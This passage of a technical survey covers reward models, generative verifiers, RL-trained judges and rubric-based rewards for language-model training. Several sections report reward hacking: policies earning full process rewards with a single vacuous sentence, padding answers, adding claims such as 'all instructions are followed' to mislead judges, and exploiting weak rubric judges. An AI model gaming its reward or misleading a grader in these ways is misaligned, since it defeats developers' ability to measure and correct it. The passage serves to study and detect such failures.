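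Yao and colleagues tested this critic on SWE-bench Verified by having it choose among eight attempts per task after 20, 40, 60 or 80 turns. For attempts by Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the critic's choices solved 57.8% to 60.4% of tasks, while random choice solved 58.6% and a perfect choice would have solved 76.2%. For attempts by Qwen 3.6 27B, the critic's choices solved 63.4% to 64.6%, while random choice solved 64.5%. SWE-RM, which read the complete trajectories, did somewhat better, with 61.6% for Nemotron and 67.6% for Qwen.

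Yao and colleagues attribute these weak results partly to changes of policy and scaffold. The learned models were trained on trajectories from other agents, and SWE-RM's data came mainly from Qwen3-Coder. They note that SWE-RM trails their own method by 6.0 points on Nemotron and only 3.8 on the newer Qwen model. However, SWE-RM gains about 3 points over random choice on both, so the gap is larger on Nemotron mostly because their method did better there. SWE-RM gained much more in its original evaluation, which used the OpenHands scaffold, but that evaluation also offered 32 candidates per task instead of 8. The learned models seem likely to be somewhat sensitive to the policy and scaffold, but no experiment here changes one of them while keeping everything else fixed.

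As an alternative, Yao and colleagues propose a language model that checks unfinished attempts against criteria written for the task. With 60 turns visible, it reached 67.6% on Nemotron and 71.4% on Qwen. They think early prediction is feasible because agents correct small mistakes but rarely abandon a wrong theory about the cause of a bug.

They also used these early scores to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, stopping every attempt after 40 turns. The trained model solved 51.6% of held-out tasks, compared with 49.7% after training on complete attempts with test results, and the early method used 52.7% fewer tokens. The lead is small, and the confidence intervals of about one point cover only randomness in the evaluation, not differences between training runs. The token saving excludes the preparation, in which a stronger model wrote the criteria by comparing earlier attempts that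 tests had already graded.

When two attempts had different test results, the early scores matched the tests' ranking only 60.9% of the time. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early score can still be useful because it depends only on what the agent has done so far, while the final result also reflects later events. Some of the disagreement may also be due to errors by the judge.

### When process scores become the reward

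In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that optimising a policy against a learned reward eventually lowers performance on the real objective. Larger reward models delayed the decline but did not prevent it. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of responses, one good and one altered to exploit the scorer. The models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several much smaller ones in most categories.

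Process reward models have the same weakness. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, with a process reward model's scores as the only reward. With a Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, but the trained policy's solutions averaged only 0.472 after rewording. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on style. Accuracy stayed close to zero, so the remaining 57% is not evidence of better reasoning. Rewording may itself lower the reward. This effect was tiny in a separate test on ordinary solutions, but that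 test used a larger Skywork model.

A second process model, from Qwen, failed faster. It looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score given to any step. Within 100 training steps, the policy had learned to write only a sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. It received the maximum reward of 1.0 while its accuracy was 0%. The sentence contains no mathematical error, so even a perfect error detector would have accepted it. The fault was in the criterion, which penalized mistakes but did not require a solution. The policy was also too weak to solve many AIME problems, so it had few chances to raise its reward by solving them correctly.

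Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found a similar failure on easier problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It solved 71.11% when the reward came from an answer checker and 31.16% when the reward was the product of a process model's step scores. These results come from two separate training runs, although Gupta and Joshi list them as a drop from one to the other. A 7-billion-parameter policy showed almost no difference, scoring 92.33% with the checker and 92.00% with the process model.

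A second process reward model helped expose the exploit. On a set of hard problems, responses from the small policy trained on process scores averaged 0.508 under the reward model used in training but 0.033 under the second. Only 1.7% of the answers were correct, although the responses followed a neat numbered format and their individual steps often looked reasonable.

Results depend heavily on how the scores enter the update. Agrawal and colleagues also tried giving each step its own advantage instead of one for the whole attempt, much as *DeepSeekMath* does. This version solved 67.7% of GSM8K even without an answer checker. Their full method, which uses the process model only when the checker rejects every attempt in a group, solved 72.1%. Adding the same restriction to the version that uses the product of step scores raised its accuracy from 31.16% to 71.0%. The process model is useful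 here because the checker takes precedence whenever the two could conflict, although the process model's biases can still affect updates on problems the policy never solves.

### Updating the process model during training

A process reward model trained in advance learns only from attempts by earlier policies. As the policy changes, its attempts look less like that data. Gupta and Joshi report that such an offline model loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds, citing the 2025 paper that introduced PRIME, a method for updating the process model along with the policy.

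Fresh step labels for every batch would cost too much, so PRIME relies on an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The reward model is itself a language model, π_φ, and its score for an attempt is the logarithm of how much more probable it makes the attempt than a reference model, π_ref, does:

$$r(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\tau_t \mid \tau_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_t \mid \tau_{<t})}$$

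Here τ_t is the token at position t, τ_{<t} is everything before it, and β sets the scale. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Developers can train the total on outcome labels with the cross-entropy loss and treat each term as the reward for its token. Adding step labels from Math-Shepherd, an automatically labelled dataset, did not improve results further.

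In PRIME, an outcome verifier such as an answer checker marks each attempt in a new batch as right or wrong. PRIME updates the reward model with these labels, then uses its token scores to help compute the advantages. The reward model thus keeps learning from the policy's current behaviour, including any new trick that the verifier rejects. However, a trick that the verifier accepts becomes a positive example for the reward model.

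## Generative verifiers: models that reason before they score

The reward models described so far score an attempt without writing anything first. A generative verifier writes out a check of the attempt, then gives its verdict as text. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from school-level mathematics. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 a month for Netflix. He also takes Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. One solution treated $10 as the price of the pair, so it counted $8 after the discount instead of $16 and concluded that Tim saves $42 rather than $34. A discriminative verifier gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. A generative verifier worked through the costs, found the mistake and gave it a probability of 0.0015.

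### GenRM: the probability of "Yes"

The method behind this example, GenRM, keeps a language model's ordinary output, which is a probability for each possible next token. In the simplest version, the prompt contains the problem x, the solution y and the question I, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The score is the probability of "Yes":

$$r_{\text{Direct}}(x, y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

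SWE-RM, the reward model for coding agents, uses almost the same score. The model writes no reasoning in this version, so it still counts as a discriminative verifier under the definition used here. It performed about as well as a conventional discriminative verifier, or slightly better.

The reasoning version, GenRM-CoT, first writes a step-by-step check v of the solution and then answers the question. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written reasoning.) Each sampled check is different, so the verifier can write K of them and average the results:

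$$r_{\text{CoT}}(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v^{(i)}, I), \qquad v^{(i)} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}})$$

Here I_CoT is the instruction to verify step by step. Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. They normally set K to 32.

Suppose the verifier writes three checks of the solution to Tim's problem. In the first, it also overlooks "each" and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95. In the other two, it catches the mistake and gives 0.05 and 0.02. The average is 1.02 / 3 = 0.34. If a correct solution to the same problem averages 0.80, the verifier ranks it above the wrong one, whereas the first check alone would have reversed the order. A discriminative verifier returns the same number each time it reads the same solution, so averaging repeated runs would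 not help.

Training uses the standard next-token loss, L_SFT, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the target text:

$$L_{\text{GenRM}} = L_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{verify}}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{correct}})$$

D_verify contains solutions, each followed by a check and a final "Yes" or "No", and D_correct contains correct solutions. Training on both teaches the same model to solve problems and to verify solutions, and λ sets the balance between the two. Verifiers trained without D_correct (λ = 0) did worse on every task, but adding too many solutions also hurt performance.

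A program wrote the checks in D_verify for string-manipulation tasks. For GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks using a correct reference solution, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right verdict. Filtering by verdict alone would not have been enough, because a model that guesses between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. The finished verifier is not given a reference solution.

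Zhang and colleagues tested GenRM by best-of-N selection, in which the verifier picks one of N candidate solutions. Compared with a single attempt, this raised the share of solved problems from 5% to 45.3% on the string-manipulation tasks and from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K. These 2024 results used Gemma 2B or Gemini 1.0 Pro as the generator. The largest base model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) scores 92.6% on GSM8K without a verifier or any reinforcement learning.

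Comparing against a single attempt also overstates how much the written reasoning contributes. On university-level abstract algebra, a single attempt solved 37.9% of problems, selection by a discriminative verifier solved 50.0%, and selection by GenRM-CoT solved 53.5%, so most of the improvement came from having a trained verifier at all. On elementary mathematics, the reasoning added only half a point. On harder competition problems, GenRM-CoT matched the discriminative verifier's best-of-32 result with only five candidates per problem. But at 32 checks per candidate, the verifier writes 160 checks to avoid generating 27 candidates.

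### Training a judge by reinforcement learning

GenRM learns by imitating written checks. Later judges also learn by trial and error. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and a simple rule rewards it if the verdict matches a known label. Judging then has a checkable answer, even when the text being judged is an essay or a piece of advice.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which they treated as the standard of correct judgement. The larger model scored responses to a wide range of user requests on a scale from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples.

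Training begins with distillation, in which the small judge learns to reproduce the large judge's written reasoning and final score. GRPO follows. The small judge writes eight judgements of the same response and receives a reward for each:

$$r(s, \hat{s}) = \frac{81 - (\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

Here s is the large judge's score and ŝ is the small judge's. The constant 81 is the largest possible squared error, 9². An output without a valid score earns −1. If the large judge gives 7 and the small judge gives 5, the squared error is 4 and the reward is 77/81, or about 0.951. If the small judge gave 2 instead, the reward would be 56/81, or about 0.691. The update still discourages the 5 if the other seven judgements are 7 and earn 1.0, even though 0.951 is a high reward.

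Reinforcement learning mainly improved the judges' formatting. After distillation, 5 to 10% of outputs were malformed, for example because the model repeated itself without stopping. GRPO reduced this to less than 1%. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with gpt-oss-120b using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The 8-billion-parameter judge reached 89.3 with distillation and GRPO, and 86.0 with GRPO alone.

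Longer reasoning also raised agreement, from 79.9 for judges that wrote 43 tokens on average to 86.0 at 200 tokens and 89.3 at 982. However, a 14-billion-parameter judge that wrote no reasoning reached 87.8 after training on the same scores, so on this test a larger model made up for most of the missing reasoning. Agreement on a fixed set of responses is also weak evidence of how well a judge works as a training reward, since some policies trained on the reasoning judges learned to write text that got undeservedly high scores even from gpt-oss-120b.

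For policy training, the researchers used the judge's expected score, which weights each possible score by its probability, rather than its single most likely score. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.7 and 7 a probability of 0.3, the reward is 6.3. As in GenRM, using the probabilities preserves differences that a plain verdict would lose.

### What the judge-training methods of 2025 changed

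Before this recipe, several methods had trained judges by reinforcement learning. They differ in where the labels come from, what the judge writes and which behaviour earns a reward. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mainly changed what the judge writes. Its 27-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-GRM, first writes its own criteria for a request, then critiques the responses and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Because each response gets its own score, the judge can handle one response, a pair or a longer list. During training, it earns +1 if it gives the highest score to the response with the best label, or, when there is only one response, if its score equals the label. Otherwise it earns −1. Existing human preference data can therefore be used for training.

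DeepSeek-GRM can also sample several judgements and add up their scores. A single judgement has only ten possible scores, so ties are common, while the total of eight judgements can range from 8 to 80. A separate reward model can filter out poor judgements before the scores are added.

Models that write criteria and critiques did not always beat models that only give a score. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares many judges on PPE, a benchmark of response pairs that covers both human preference and correctness. DeepSeek-GRM chose the right response in 62.2% of cases, or 65.2% with 32 samples and the filter. A discriminative reward model from the same developer, with the same size and number of training pairs, reached 67.5%. DeepSeek-GRM's developers report better results for it across a wider set of benchmarks.

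J1, a method from Meta, trains a judge on 22,000 response pairs without human preference labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response is one that does not reach the known answer. For 17,000 ordinary user requests, a language model alters the request and answers the altered version, and that answer becomes the worse response to the original request. The labels are easy to produce and usually correct because of how the pairs are built. A judge trained on them may learn more about whether a response answers the request than about finer differences in quality.

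J1 also changes the reward. Judges that compare two responses often change their verdict when the order changes, so J1 shows each pair in both orders and gives a reward of 1 only if both verdicts are right. A judge that guesses at random each time would get this reward a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if it saw only one order. Another version of J1 scores each response separately from 0 to 10, so order cannot matter, and receives the reward if it gives the better response the higher score.

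This training raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on PPE from 65.8% to 69.6%. On JudgeBench, a set of harder response pairs on which a judge must pick the correct response in both orders, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 60.0%. The much larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.9% on JudgeBench without special training as a judge, so general reasoning ability can matter more than specialised training.

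Results for RM-R1, a judge that writes criteria before it evaluates responses, also suggest that reasoning helps most when the judge can check a response by working something out. *RM-R1* (2025) reports accuracy on chat, mathematics, code and safety. A 7-billion-parameter version built on an ordinary Qwen model averaged 70.2%, about the same as an 8-billion-parameter discriminative reward model at 70.1%. Starting from a Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs raised the mathematics score from 67.0% to 83.9% but lowered the safety score from 92.6% to 85.3%. The discriminative model scored 95.7% on safety, higher than either version.

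All these rewards depend on the verdict, so they can also reinforce bad reasoning that leads to a correct verdict. DeepSeek-GRM had a related problem. When its developers told it in advance which response was best, it sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company StepFun, describes MetaRM, an additional verifier that lowers the judge's reward when a correct preference rests on flawed logic. According to *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026), DeepSeekMath-V2's training also checks the verifier's own analysis. Each of these checks needs a standard for good reasoning, which the preference label does not provide.

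### Judges with and without a reference answer

Some judges receive a trusted reference answer along with the response, and others receive only the task and the response. A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing, so it can accept correct answers that a rule-based checker rejects because of how they are written.

General-Verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, and xVerify, which comes in several sizes, are small models trained to check responses against a reference answer. General-Verifier writes out its reasoning before the verdict. xVerify gives the verdict directly, which makes it discriminative rather than generative even though it uses a reference answer. Huang and colleagues tested both on responses that a rule-based checker had not accepted, about one in six of which was correct. General-Verifier accepted 86% of the correct responses,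 and the 3-billion-parameter xVerify accepted 78%. About 90% of the responses each model accepted were correct.

Huang and colleagues used such models in a hybrid verifier during training. Rules check every response first, and the model checks only those they reject. With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in this role, the policy averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with rules alone. In a similar experiment on general-science questions, where the rules miss more correct answers, the hybrid verifier led by 3.6 points.

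*Step 3.5 Flash* reports a similar average gain of 2.0% from replacing a rule-based checker with a model on science and mathematics tasks, over 450 training steps. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model matters most when answers are hard to check, and less on contest problems with numerical answers. However, Huang and colleagues' gain of 2.3 points came from one of these contest datasets, so the benefit probably also depends on the policy and the particular checker. gpt-oss-120b gave the correct verdict on 95.2% of 168 difficult comparisons.

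A reference answer simplifies the judge's task but doesn't prevent mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study on 500 competition problems in which a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker in the same study accepted no wrong responses and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. The hybrid design only partly limits this risk, because any wrong response that the rules reject goes to the model, which may accept it.

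Developers can use judges without a reference answer to train models on tasks that have none, such as writing or open-ended advice. They can also use them on problems whose answer nobody has recorded, but then the judge must in effect solve the problem or find the error itself. Gupta and Joshi report that one such verifier rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter. Such a judge may therefore become less reliable as the policy improves, unless the judge improves too.

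*AgentV-RL* (2026) tries to build a stronger verifier by training it to work as an agent. The verifier earns +1 if its verdict matches the true label and −1 if not. When choosing among 128 candidate solutions per problem, a 4-billion-parameter verifier of this kind chose a correct one for 53.3% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 36.7% for a reasoning model of the same size without this training. The contest has only 30 problems, so the difference is five problems. On a set of 500 easier problems, the figures were 79.0% and 72.4%.

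### What developers say these models replaced

Technical reports published in 2026 by three Chinese developers of open-weight models describe using generative reward models in training. *DeepSeek-V4* goes furthest. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models, which output a single number and required extensive human annotation, with a generative reward model that evaluates the policy's trajectories using written criteria. The policy itself serves as the reward model, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train both its judging and its answers.

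The design extends GenRM's idea that one model can learn both to solve problems and to verify solutions. DeepSeek says the design makes scoring robust and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, but the description of the method gives no measurements to support this. A judge that shares its parameters with the policy might overlook the same errors the policy does. For tasks that are easy to verify, DeepSeek still relies on rules and test cases.

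*GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI, adds generative reward models to rules and discriminative reward models for scoring general conversation and writing. The report says it combines them because each has a different weakness. Rules are precise but cover only what a programmer can specify. Discriminative models are efficient and give stable scores, but the policy can exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative models resist this better, according to the report, but their scores vary more from one reading to the next.

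Zhipu handles agent training separately. Its coding agents learn in more than 10,000 environments built from real software problems and command-line tasks with checkable results. StepFun also uses rules for code, but uses models where rules work badly. A language model grades search tasks by matching the entities in the answer, and a judge with a rubric grades research reports. For tasks without a checkable answer, a generative model compares each response with a fixed reference response.

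In these reports, DeepSeek replaced discriminative reward models with generative ones, and StepFun replaced a rule-based answer checker with a generative model. Tests and rules still graded coding tasks. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes reasoning-based reward models as under-explored for agents. It cites one system for search agents, Atom-Searcher, which uses an untrained 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to score individual steps.

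### The cost of judging

A reasoning judge generates text for every attempt the policy makes, and that text may be longer than the attempt. In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the policy could generate up to 2,048 tokens and the judge up to 4,096. Policy training used four machines with eight Nvidia A100 processors each, and the judges used another four of the same size. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, which is about 3,840 processor-hours for the policy and the same for the judges.

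Training the judge takes less compute. At the speeds the researchers report, distillation would take about 160 to 240 processor-hours and reinforcement learning 640 to 1,280. These figures exclude the compute used to score the training responses with gpt-oss-120b. A developer can reuse the trained judge for several policies, but has to repeat the judging in every run.

Comparing attempts in pairs takes even more compute. Scoring a group of eight attempts separately requires eight scores, but comparing every pair requires 28 comparisons, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware, so they kept those experiments small. StepFun avoids this growth by comparing each attempt only once, against a fixed reference response.

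Repeated sampling can reduce the variation that Zhipu reports in generative scores, but it takes much more computation. Averaging eight judgements takes eight times the computation and would cut the random error by a factor of about 2.8 if their errors were independent. Errors that the judgements share would remain. With 32 samples per comparison, J1's 70-billion-parameter judge improved on PPE only from 69.6% to 70.4%.

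Calling the judge less often is the most effective way to reduce its overhead. In Huang and colleagues' hybrid, a small model checks only the responses that the rules don't accept, which added 25.7% to the training time. The equal split between policy and judge in the other setup is partly due to their similar size, so a small judge paired with a large policy would take a smaller share. Long agent tasks could increase the judge's computation again, since a judge that reviews the whole attempt must process up to hundreds of tool calls and their results before it generates any output.

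## Rubrics: written criteria applied by a model

A rubric gives a judge the criteria for one task in advance, so the judge relies less on a general prompt and its own training. Developers use rubrics for work that tests can't fully cover, such as medical advice, long reports or the look of a web interface. Rubrics can also supplement an answer checker. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

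*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Two criteria have a weight of 5: using the standard formula, which gives a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, and recommending only about 150 milliequivalents in the first four hours. Explaining why the first dose is so much smaller has a weight of 4, and showing the calculation has a weight of 3.

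Anyone can read and edit these lines, as with a test suite. But a short program can't tell whether a free-form answer explains the smaller dose, so a language model has to judge. A rubric combines the explicit criteria of a hand-written grader with the model judgment of a learned verifier. As Gupta and Joshi note, it can also fail like either one, through badly specified criteria or wrong verdicts.

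### From verdicts to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the judge's verdicts into a reward with a weighted average. Criterion k has a weight w_k, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge returns g_k = 1 if the criterion holds for the response and 0 if it does not:

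$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a user asks about a twisted ankle. The rubric gives 5 points for advising a doctor's visit if the user can't put weight on the foot, 3 for recommending rest and keeping the ankle raised, and 2 for not recommending antibiotics. A response advises the doctor's visit and recommends rest, but doesn't mention raising the ankle or recommend antibiotics. It should earn (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If the judge overlooks the missing advice about raising the ankle, the reward becomes (5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 1.0.

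*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts penalties and divides by the positive weights only, so the same response earns 5/8, or 0.625. For any one task, the two formulas differ only by a fixed shift and scale, which GRPO's normalisation removes. *AdvancedIF* (2025) is stricter and gives a reward of 1 only if the response meets every criterion. Under this rule, the judge's mistake in the ankle example would raise the reward from 0 to 1.

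A judge can also read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10, which leaves the weighting of the criteria to the judge. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results with this method. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a judge's score without a rubric. Using the same general criteria for every question worked less well than writing criteria for each question.

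### Training with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how wrong verdicts and incomplete criteria affect training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. In each domain, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, keeping all other settings the same.

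A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) provided the reference reward, which was not used in training. The panel graded the same responses with the same rubrics and formula, so a gap between the proxy and reference rewards reflects different verdicts. On responses from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both domains. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria, compared with about 5% for the strong judge.

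Every 25 training steps, the researchers collected responses to 300 test questions per domain. They picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate at check } t = \frac{\sum_{c \in X_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c}$$

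Here C_t is the set of newly credited criteria across all test questions, X_t is the subset that the whole panel rejects, and w_c is the weight of criterion c. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%.

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Some new credits are due to chance, because a criterion that the policy meets, misses and then meets again counts as new the second time, but chance alone would not easily explain the 26-point rise in medicine. The policy may have run out of easy real improvements while it could still exploit the judge's mistakes.

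In medicine, the panel's reward for the weak-judge policy rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy's HealthBench score similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain, ending at 0.277. The strong-judge policy reached 0.316 at the same point. Training with the weak judge still improved the policy, but only in the first half of the run.

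Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher rewards from the panel. Their exploitation rates started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The researchers trained these policies only on medical questions with the weak judge.

The weak judge's own reward peaked at or near the end of each run, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that doesn't need a panel. They sample responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the average log-probability of the response tokens with and without the rubric in the prompt. The difference approaches zero as the policy learns to write as if it had seen the rubric. In all four main runs, the difference peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward peaking. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained medical policy could already earn 0.75 from the panel, compared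 with 0.25 without it.

### Three ways to misread a criterion

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 compared the judges' explanations and described why the training judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three groups. The table gives an invented example for each group, about a patient who has just started warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting.

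| Failure | Share | Criterion | Response that the judge wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Tells the patient to have regular blood tests and to report unusual bleeding | Mentions only the blood tests |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Explains that ibuprofen is risky because it makes bleeding more likely | Says to avoid ibuprofen but gives no reason |
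| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | States that sudden changes in vitamin K intake alter the drug's effect | Recommends a balanced diet |

The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types of failure were nearly the same for both and changed little between domains or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these failures reflect basic difficulties in checking rubrics rather than weaknesses of one model. Clearer instructions may not help much, because the grading prompt already instructed the judges to reject a criterion if the response missed any part of it. The similar proportions could partly reflect the tendencies of the models that described and sorted the cases.

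Text unrelated to any criterion can also influence a judge. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF*, the policy learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge. The developers added two criteria for detecting such tricks to every rubric, and they report that this solved the problem.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created such errors deliberately. They added 0.5 to the rubric reward whenever a second judge detected a particular feature, such as self-praise. Training without a bonus raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1, and training with a bonus for particular words raised it only to 44.4. In two of the eight settings, the policy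 never learned to exploit the bonus.

### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

An accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. To measure this kind of specification error, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy from the strong-judge run with the original model on 500 questions. The panel judged each pair of responses with the rubric and again without it. Of the 432 questions where both methods produced a winner, the panel preferred the trained model on 373 with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 355 without it. On 304 questions, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

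When the panel rated the responses without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model was better only on completeness, which rose from 4.56 to 5.63. Factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The average response had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Criteria that rewarded a response for including something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' total weight, while criteria that demanded correctness or the absence of something made up 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might be false, padded or off the point. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

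Responses that met more inclusion criteria also tended to be longer and to contain more wrong claims, although the proportion of wrong claims did not rise. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test the cause by training a policy on rebalanced rubrics. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench questions and gave 22.5% of the weight to correctness and avoidance. On these questions, the same trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it in 33% of decided cases, compared with 70% for the original rubrics. The lower figure is consistent with the explanation, but the questions also differ.

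The judges without a rubric still had a prompt that defined five qualities and instructed them to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate response to a longer list with several errors. The experiment therefore measures a conflict between the detailed rubric for each question and a general standard that the researchers wrote. The general standard seems closer to what a patient would want, but no patients or physicians took part in this comparison.

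A stronger judge reduced the decline in overall quality but did not prevent it. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

All of this evidence comes from small policies, two domains and one training run per setting. The panel also makes errors. Measured against about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts, its members had F1 scores of 79.7 to 80.9, averaged over passes and fails. The strong training judge scored 80.2, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, and some of the errors attributed to it may be the panel's. The weak judge scored 76.3, only about four points lower, although training on its verdicts gave a much worse result. Unanimous verdicts are also weaker evidence than they seem. Gupta and Joshi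 cite a study in which nine frontier judges made such similar errors that their combined votes were worth about two independent ones.

### Who writes the rubric, and when

Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on rubrics from different sources. Human annotators wrote about 10 criteria for each general task and 18 for each expert task in science or mathematics. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote another set. The first two columns of results show scores on human-written rubrics for held-out tasks. The last two show win rates before and after a correction for response length on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares two models' responses.

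| Training reward | General tasks | Expert tasks | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Judge without a rubric | 58.8 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Model-written rubrics | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human-written rubrics, updated during training | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

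Human-written rubrics did better than model-written ones on most measures. The held-out scores are somewhat biased in their favour, because people wrote the held-out rubrics under the same rules. On AlpacaEval, correcting for length removes their entire gain over the original model, which suggests that the policy won mainly by writing longer answers. Only the updated rubrics led to an improvement after the correction.

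Before each training step, o3-mini updates the rubric by comparing eight pairs of responses, each with one response from the current policy and one from an earlier version. The model lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into about eight new weighted criteria, after removing duplicates. For example, a rubric about testing for carbon dioxide gives full marks to any response that says limewater turns milky, even if it adds irrelevant chemistry. Comparing two such responses can reveal the padding, and a new criterion can then discourage it.

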